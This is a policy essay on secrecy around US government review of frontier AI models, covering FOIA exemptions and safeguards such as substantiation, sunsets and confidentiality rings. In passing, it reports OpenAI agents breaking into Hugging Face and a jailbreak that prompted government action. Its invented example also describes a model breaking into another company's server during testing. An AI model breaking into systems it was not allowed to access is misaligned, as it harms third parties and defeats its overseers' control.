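The claim that the framework is classified looks weak if officials showed the text to people without security clearances. The government may generally show classified documents only to people with clearances, and a commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* pointed out that most staff at AI companies have none.

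The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Most of the framework probably does not qualify for that protection, because it is a government document about the government's own procedures. A list of customers is not obviously information about a threat or a defence either.

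Exemption 5 protects the discussion that comes before a decision. The US Supreme Court held in 1975 that the exemption does not generally protect the rules an agency then applies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told the Daily Signal that final decisions like the framework are "textbook public records". But the government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover a final document in full. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had circulated widely within the government. The judge objected to governing by secret law. The framework has also gone outside the government, to private companies. But if it is validly classified, the government can withhold it without relying on the privilege.

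The claim for withholding the draft order is much stronger, because Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and lawyers' advice. But the government identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. Withholding it leaves the public with no statement of which law authorises them. Officials could name the statute without revealing their lawyers' advice about it.

### The argument against secret rules

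The case for publishing the framework has three premises:

1. People must be able to find out the rules that bind them.
2. The public must be able to tell whether officials apply those rules fairly.
3. A voluntary scheme works as a rule if the government has real power over companies that refuse.

A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that taking part in the framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The events of June support this. The government took one company's best models off the market, and two weeks later another company restricted a launch at the government's request, though it plainly disliked doing so.

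Those events are good evidence of the government's power but weaker evidence about the framework. They happened before the framework existed, and a reported jailbreak prompted the action against Anthropic, not a refusal to take part in a review. The Center for American Progress goes too far when it writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. No company is publicly known to have declined a review under the finished framework and suffered for it. Still, every developer knows what happened to Anthropic, and the threat of similar treatment can get them to comply even if the government never carries it out.

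American law already recognises that people should be able to know the rules applied to them. FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules, and an agency cannot use a rule it should have published against someone who had no actual notice of it. The government would answer that the framework is an offer, not a rule, and that a developer with doubts can ask whether its model is covered. But a developer can ask only once it has a model under development, after it has spent much of the money. Review also takes time and effort, and The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that a company can plan for the rules if it knows them and otherwise has to guess.

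Because the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies fairly. Anthropic lost its two models for 18 days after ninety minutes' notice, while OpenAI spent 13 days in a limited launch after talks with the government. The administration was also in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The two companies' models may have posed different dangers, or the administration may have acted on a grudge. The secrecy also harms an administration that acted fairly, because it cannot prove that it did.

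The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but the text of the framework alone would not rule it out. To detect favouritism, an independent reviewer would have to compare the criteria with the actual decisions, which would also require the partners' names.

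### What adversaries and competitors could learn

The Next Web identifies the best argument for secrecy, which is that an adversary who reads the framework learns what the government does and does not check. It says the administration had not made this argument publicly by September. A developer could also tune a model to score just below a published threshold. These are sound reasons to hide test questions and exact thresholds, but the order deals with those separately, and Protect Democracy has not asked for them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told the Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," though he accepts that the tests may deserve classification.

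The government argues that it can withhold the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists. This is a reasonable commercial claim, since a rival that knew which banks and utilities wanted a new model could approach them first. Under current law, a company needs to show only modest harm, if any, for Exemption 4 to apply. But companies do not always keep such names secret. Anthropic, for instance, published the names of some of its partners for Mythos Preview. The decision to approve a partner is also the government's own information, even if a company supplied the name.

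Security is a better reason to hide the names, at least for a while. An organisation with early access to a model that is good at hacking is a target for anyone who wants to steal that access. Most of this danger ends once the public can use the model too, and the names are then about as sensitive as any other customer list.

Neither argument applies to the whole framework. Its exact contents are unknown, but the order and the leaks suggest what such a document would include.

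| Part | Who could exploit it | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and exact thresholds | Attackers; developers who want to avoid review | The types of danger it tests for |
| Steps, deadlines and reviewing offices | Hardly anyone | Everything |
| Security for the models under review | Thieves | That it limits access and keeps logs |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Applicants could tailor their applications | Everything |
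| Partners' names | Rivals; attackers before the public release | Numbers and sectors at once, names later unless a company shows harm |
| Legal authority | Nobody | Everything |

This makes it hard to accept the government's statement that it could not separate and release any part of the 60 pages. The framework presumably repeats parts of the public order, such as the 30-day limit, and those parts cannot be secret. The energy regulator FERC made a similar change in 2020, when it stopped publishing even redacted notices of cybersecurity fines, but the public could still read the standards that companies had to meet.

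Critics of the secrecy are asking for partial publication. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to the president to request publication of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. "Operational details" is too broad, since it could include how the government guards a model, but the rest of the request is compatible with both arguments for secrecy.

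### The costs of keeping the framework secret

The best-documented harm is that developers whom officials did not brief do not know the rules. Nolan found that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some fear that customers will move to closed models that look "government-approved", which is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has happened. The exemption may even help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer regulatory hurdles.

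According to Protect Democracy, Congress has to legislate without seeing the framework. Several senators have written to the administration to ask about it. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, told Nolan that AI governance should be "where it can be seen and questioned". Lawmakers also had to consider extending GOLD EAGLE's legal protections without knowing the terms on which companies take part. In its memorandum, Protect Democracy adds that a state legislature was about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones. It is not yet known whether any of these laws will be worse as a result. Officials could solve much of this problem by showing Congress the full text in confidence, though that would not help developers or the public.

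It is not publicly known whether the governments of American allies can become trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not reply, though their officials may have learned more in private. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating access to frontier AI as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. That is a fair description, but it would remain largely true if the government published the framework, because American officials and companies would still make the decisions.

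Researchers do not know whether the review would catch the kind of failure that occurred in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. Within about six weeks, outsiders could see how OpenAI's safeguards had failed, but they still cannot see what the government checks before such a model is released. Protect Democracy argues that researchers may therefore duplicate or contradict the government's requirements, but it gives no example.

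The coalition's broadest warning is that secrecy will erode public trust in the government's oversight of AI. Gold reports polls showing growing public support for AI safety rules, but these polls don't measure trust in this framework, which few people may have heard of. Trust is more likely to fall if a model that passed the review later causes serious harm. Officials would then have to explain what they checked under rules the public had not seen in advance.

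## Rules that test secrecy claims

Protect Democracy had to sue to test the government's refusal to release its review framework. Most people who doubt a secrecy claim can't afford to sue, and they rarely know enough about the withheld material to argue over it. A law can make testing routine by requiring reasons for each claim, having someone check them, and setting an expiry date for the claim.

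The confidentiality section of US chemical law, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*, which Congress rewrote in 2016, is the fullest working example. It has some version of most of the safeguards below, and an AI regulator could copy much of it.

### Reasons, summaries and expiry dates

Companies often mark information confidential out of habit. A duty of substantiation discourages this by making them justify a claim when they make it. A chemical company must state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. An authorised official must certify that these statements are true. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations,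 the EPA asks further questions, beginning with what the harm would be. Companies may keep their answers confidential too. Under another rule reproduced on the site, if a company has given no reasons and does not reply when asked for them, the EPA treats the claim as waived and may publish the information.

A developer that wanted to hide a bad test score would struggle to answer these questions. The main drawback is the paperwork, both for the company and for the officials who read it.

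Segregation prevents a company from withholding a whole document because one page is secret. In American trade cases, a company that files secret information must also file a public version, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The public version must summarise the secret parts well enough for a "reasonable understanding" of their substance, or explain in full why no summary is possible. A number generally counts as adequately summarised if the public figure is within 10% of the true one. Chemical law similarly lets the EPA publish production volumes as ranges. Companies and agencies that accept the mosaic theory object that even summaries help attackers. Someone must also review each document line by line, which becomes expensive with thousands of documents.

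A sunset ends secrecy that has outlived its reason, such as FERC's refusal to name a utility that had corrected its violation a decade earlier. The EPA must warn a chemical company at least 60 days before a ten-year secrecy claim lapses, and the company can apply to renew the claim as often as it likes. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that officials said they were "scrambling" to prepare the website for renewals. Companies complained about the administrative burden and worried about staff changes, according to Mondaq's article of the same title. The worry about staff changes is reasonable, because a company could lose a real secret if the warning went to someone who had left.

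A specific event can also end secrecy. If the EPA bans a chemical, the law presumes that information about it is no longer protected, and the company has 30 days to argue otherwise. An AI regulator that ordered a model off the market could apply the same presumption to the evidence that the model was dangerous, except for details that would help someone misuse the model.

### Random review

Requiring companies to give reasons for secrecy claims achieves little if nobody reads the reasons. Chemical companies know that the EPA will check at least a quarter of most types of claims that need reasons. They don't know which claims it will check, so they have to justify all of them carefully.

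Testing secrecy claims takes considerable work. The EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* reports 10,693 final decisions on cases received between June 2016 and April 2025. About 39% of those decisions rejected at least part of the company's claim. Another 17,364 cases were still under review, although the law generally allows 90 days. When the EPA misses the deadline, the claim stands. This protects companies from losing secrets because an agency is slow, but it also means that information stays secret by default when the agency is understaffed.

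An AI regulator would have far fewer documents to check. If a dozen developers each published a framework and five model reports a year, a small team could review the redactions in all 72 documents. Each review would be harder, though, because the reviewer would have to know what a rival laboratory could learn from a paragraph about training.

### When overclaiming pays

A company that cares only about money will make a false secrecy claim when

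value of hiding the information > chance of review × penalty

If the fine for a false claim is $1 million, the expected cost of making one is $250,000 with a 25% chance of review and $20,000 with a 2% chance. A large company might spend more than $20,000 on lawyers to justify the claim.

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, and the actual fine depends on the severity of the violation. The law has no separate fine for redacting too much and no programme of reviews, so nobody knows whether the chance of a review is nearer 25% or 2%.

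| Maximum fine | Expected cost at a 25% chance of review | Expected cost at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53 as enacted) | $250,000 | $20,000 |
| $10 million (SB 53 before amendment) | $2.5 million | $200,000 |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records the cut from $10 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

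The calculation leaves out several things, some of which make overclaiming look less risky than it is. A company whose claim fails also loses the secret. If it loses the whole benefit of hiding the information, a false claim pays only when that benefit exceeds pF/(1 − p), where p is the chance of review and F is the fine. This raises the break-even point from $250,000 to about $333,000 at a 25% chance of review, but barely changes it at 2%. A company caught overclaiming may also lose the trust of customers and regulators. Employees can report overclaiming too, although Winshell found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed their protection.

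Other omissions make overclaiming look riskier than it is. A review does not always lead to a fine. Suppose the reviewer spots half of all false claims, the attorney general sues over half of those, and the average fine is half the maximum. At a 25% chance of review, the expected cost then falls from $250,000 to $31,250. Delay also weakens deterrence, because a company that mainly wants to avoid bad headlines in launch week gets the full benefit even if the information comes out a year later. If those headlines would have cost it $10 million, the fine would have to be $40 million to deter it at a 25% chance of review. A faster review may therefore do more good than a larger fine.

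Penalties also carry a risk, because a company that feared a fine for every rejected redaction might publish something an attacker could use. The law should therefore punish claims that a company knew were false or made recklessly, and reject good-faith mistakes without penalty. Chemical law only partly does this, since it requires the company's certificate to be true but has no penalty specifically for overclaiming. Anyone with access who wilfully leaks protected information, however, can be imprisoned for up to a year, so an official who is unsure about a claim has more to fear from releasing information than from withholding it.

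### Hattingh's override and challenge procedure

None of these rules helps when a secrecy claim is valid but the public needs the information anyway. Hattingh drafted a public-interest override for this case, under which a developer could not redact a trade secret if publishing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer assesses and manages them. The developer could still redact the same passage to protect public safety or national security. The law could also settle some cases in advance, for instance by always exempting model weights from disclosure and requiring developers to describe safety tests in enough detail for readers to judge whether they are adequate.

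Hattingh paired the override with a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends the state attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general evaluates them, either at the office's discretion or as a duty.
3. If the attorney general objects to a redaction, the developer can defend it or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer's document is released in its updated form.

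The third step is the most useful, because it can resolve a dispute without revealing the secret. For example, a developer that wants to hide how its test works might agree to publish the test's error rate. Hattingh would also consider giving the reviews to an independent body, and notes that under chemical law, members of the public can petition for a challenge.

The draft leaves open what happens if the two sides still disagree. Under chemical law, the EPA generally gives the company 30 days' notice before releasing anything, and the company can use that time to sue. But a lawsuit could outlast the commercial life of a model, so an AI law would also need a quick hearing. The state would need lawyers and technical experts to run the procedure. Private auditors would be cheaper, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge secrecy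 claims. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci cites a 2025 EU ruling on credit scoring under which courts and supervisory authorities, not the company, decide whether information is protected. In California, the company decides unless the attorney general takes it to court.

The override carries the greater legal risk, because a developer could challenge it as an unconstitutional taking. Hattingh mainly proposes to address this by passing the override early, before companies can reasonably expect permanent secrecy. That would have been easier in 2025. California has since let companies redact trade secrets without any such exception, so companies could now argue that they relied on existing law. The state could reduce this risk by applying an override only to documents published after it takes effect.

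Hattingh's "necessary" is stricter than the "could" that troubled Judge Torruella in the Massachusetts cigarette law, but it refers to informing the public rather than preventing harm. Chemical law requires disclosure when it is necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk. A court that shared Torruella's doubts would probably be more comfortable with the chemical law standard, though the public would see less under it.

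Besides a compensation scheme, Musser suggests two arguments a state could make in court. Governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying for it, and states have traditionally had more freedom to limit property rights when protecting public health. Nobody knows whether judges would extend either argument to AI safety tests.

### Confidentiality rings and outside experts

Courts hearing competition cases in Europe often have to let one company argue over evidence that contains another's business secrets. One solution is a confidentiality ring, a group of named people who may read the evidence but may not pass it on.

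Gauci cites *RegioJet a.s. v České dráhy a.s.* (2023) as an example, but the Court of Justice of the European Union approved a different procedure in that case, one used at an earlier stage. RegioJet, a Czech train operator, was seeking damages from the Czech national railway and wanted documents that might have been temporarily protected because they were written for a competition investigation. The Court held that a judge may order the railway to hand over the documents, keep them under seal, and check whether they qualify for protection before RegioJet sees them. It said this could help prevent "excessive recourse" to the exemption.

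It also ruled that Czech law could not extend the temporary protection to everything a company had submitted to the investigators. A record that the company would have kept anyway does not gain this protection just because an authority has a copy. AI law would benefit from the same principle. A developer's ordinary test logs should not become secret merely because the developer sent them to the regulator with a confidential report.

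The European Commission described confidentiality rings in guidance it gave national courts in 2020. Hausfeld's *Commission publishes guidance on confidentiality in damages actions* explains that they can have two levels. Outside lawyers and advisers in the inner ring usually see the most sensitive evidence, while companies' own lawyers and representatives in the outer ring see the rest. Everyone signs an undertaking to the court. A judge may also appoint an independent expert to write a summary without the secrets. The guidance is not binding, and courts can use only the measures that their national law allows.

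In a dispute over an AI safety report, the inner ring could include the requester's lawyer and a technical expert who does not work for a competitor. Michael Mabee might have made a better case against FERC if his lawyer had been able to read the utilities' names. But the lawyer could not have told him the names, and the public would have learned nothing until the judge ruled. Rings also do not stop companies from claiming that too much is confidential. In *Confidentiality claims in closed investigation files*, Hausfeld, a law firm that represents claimants in such cases, complains of "ultimately unsustainable confidentiality claims."

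Outside experts can work for the regulator in a similar way, even if nobody has sued, and make up for its lack of technical staff. Gauci suggests paying for secure reading rooms through a levy on industry. Companies may object that an expert could later join a competitor. Critics of secrecy worry that an expert who finds something alarming must keep quiet about it.

Under chemical law, a doctor who needs to know what a patient has been exposed to can learn the chemical's identity by signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, the doctor can get the information first and sign later. The doctor may then tell the patient without risking prosecution under that law. An expert who learns that a model has broken into a hospital's computers should have a similar freedom to warn the people at risk.

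### Legislators and published totals

Regulators also need oversight, which Congress can provide by requesting the confidential information they hold. Under chemical law, the EPA must give any information it holds to an authorised congressional committee that asks in writing. The EPA tells the company 15 days beforehand, but the company cannot delay the transfer by suing. The Federal Trade Commission must tell the owner immediately when Congress asks for confidential material.

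Companies object that politicians leak, and each additional copy does increase that risk. A committee could reduce it by reading the most dangerous passages at the regulator's office. Only committees hold the right, so an individual congressman such as Greg Casar could not use it. A committee whose majority is friendly to the regulator or the company may never use the right.

Publishing totals is the easiest safeguard, and it shows when a regulator is doing nothing. The EPA's backlog figures are an example. The agency also publishes a spreadsheet of completed cases with a short reason for each decision. The law requires it to give a public code to each chemical whose secrecy claim it approves, and to list the codes every year with each claim's expiry date.

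An AI regulator could keep a similar register of redactions, listing the developer's name, the ground for each redaction and the date the redaction expires. People would then know what was missing and when to ask for it. California's incident totals might identify developers, but developers could not raise that objection to the register because the redacted documents already name them.

### Sorting one report

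Suppose a developer gives a regulator a report on a new model shortly before releasing it. Training took 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With its safeguards off, the model scored 71 out of 100 on a test of whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The safeguards failed to stop 0.4% of dangerous requests. During testing, the model broke into another company's server. The regulator allows the release on condition that the developer improves the safeguards. The example is invented, and the time limits below are rough suggestions.

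| Item | Real reason for secrecy | Who should see it | How long it stays secret | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Thieves and rivals could run the model | The developer; inspectors can test them without taking a copy | While the model is dangerous or valuable | No |
| Total compute | Rivals could estimate its cost and efficiency | The regulator exactly; the public to within 10% | One year for the exact figure | Yes |
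| Hazardous test score | Mostly embarrassment | Everyone | Until the model's release | Yes |
| Test questions | Some are dangerous, and developers could train on them | The evaluator and vetted experts | Until the test is retired; longer for dangerous questions | No |
| Test method | Rivals could copy it | The regulator and experts bound to secrecy; a summary for the public | Two years | Yes |
| Safeguard failure rate | Attackers could look for the weakest model | The regulator at once; the public later | Until the repair, or 90 days at most | Yes |
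| Incident | Attackers could repeat it; embarrassment | The victim and the regulator at once; the public later | Until the repair, or 135 days at most | No |
| Data-centre location | Sabotage; rivals could estimate capacity | The regulator and emergency services exactly; the county for the public | While the site operates, for details that are not already public | Yes |
| Regulator's decision and reasons | None, apart from dangerous details | Everyone | Not secret; a separate annex for the details | Yes |

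Secure enclaves could let an evaluator test the weights without revealing the questions to the developer. The 135-day limit for the incident is the one Anthropic set itself for publishing the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

A rival could combine a model's total compute with its public test scores to estimate how efficient the developer's methods are, which is a reason to keep the figure secret. But without the figure, people cannot tell whether the law covers the model. A rounded figure of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> would settle that question here, because it is within 10% of the true figure and well above California's threshold. Rounding works less well for a model close to the threshold, but the regulator could then confirm which side the model is on.

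Whether to publish the hazardous score is harder to decide. Someone who wants to make a weapon could use a list of scores to choose a model, and publication cannot be undone. But governments and the companies that build on the model need to know how much depends on its safeguards. Attackers can also compare models by trying them, while a hospital or a small government has little chance of repeating the test. Publishing the score at release therefore seems right for a model that the public can use only through the developer's safeguards. It is less clearly right for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people can remove its safeguards, though by then the developer has already released the dangerous model.

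Keeping the test method secret protects the developer's investment, and companies might spend less on inventing good safety tests if competitors could copy them for free. But safety tests are among the few trade secrets that the public would like competitors to copy, and outsiders cannot judge a score of 71 without knowing how the developer measured it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the method secret temporarily and, in the meantime, publish a summary of who took the test, what they had to do and how the graders scored it. Hattingh's override would allow more to be published if the summary was not enough.

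Even at a failure rate of 0.4%, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success. Developers can fairly say that publishing the rate before they fix the problem would attract such people. Customers can reply that they are exposed in the meantime and could take precautions if they knew the rate. The danger of publishing is modest because the rate does not identify which requests work, and a short delay gives the developer time for a repair. Without the 90-day limit, a developer that never finished the repair could keep the rate secret forever.

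The arguments about disclosing data-centre locations are the same as in Texas, where officials feared sabotage and residents wanted to know about water and electricity use. Naming the county usually gives neighbours enough information to find out more. A large building with its own substation is also hard to hide from people nearby, so the case for secrecy is stronger for the floor plan and security arrangements.

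The regulator should publish the reasons for its decision, including why it thought a 0.4% failure rate acceptable and what it told the developer to change, so that other developers can prepare for their own reviews. Exact thresholds and test questions can go in the annex instead, since officials may argue that a full public explanation would teach developers how to pass the next review.
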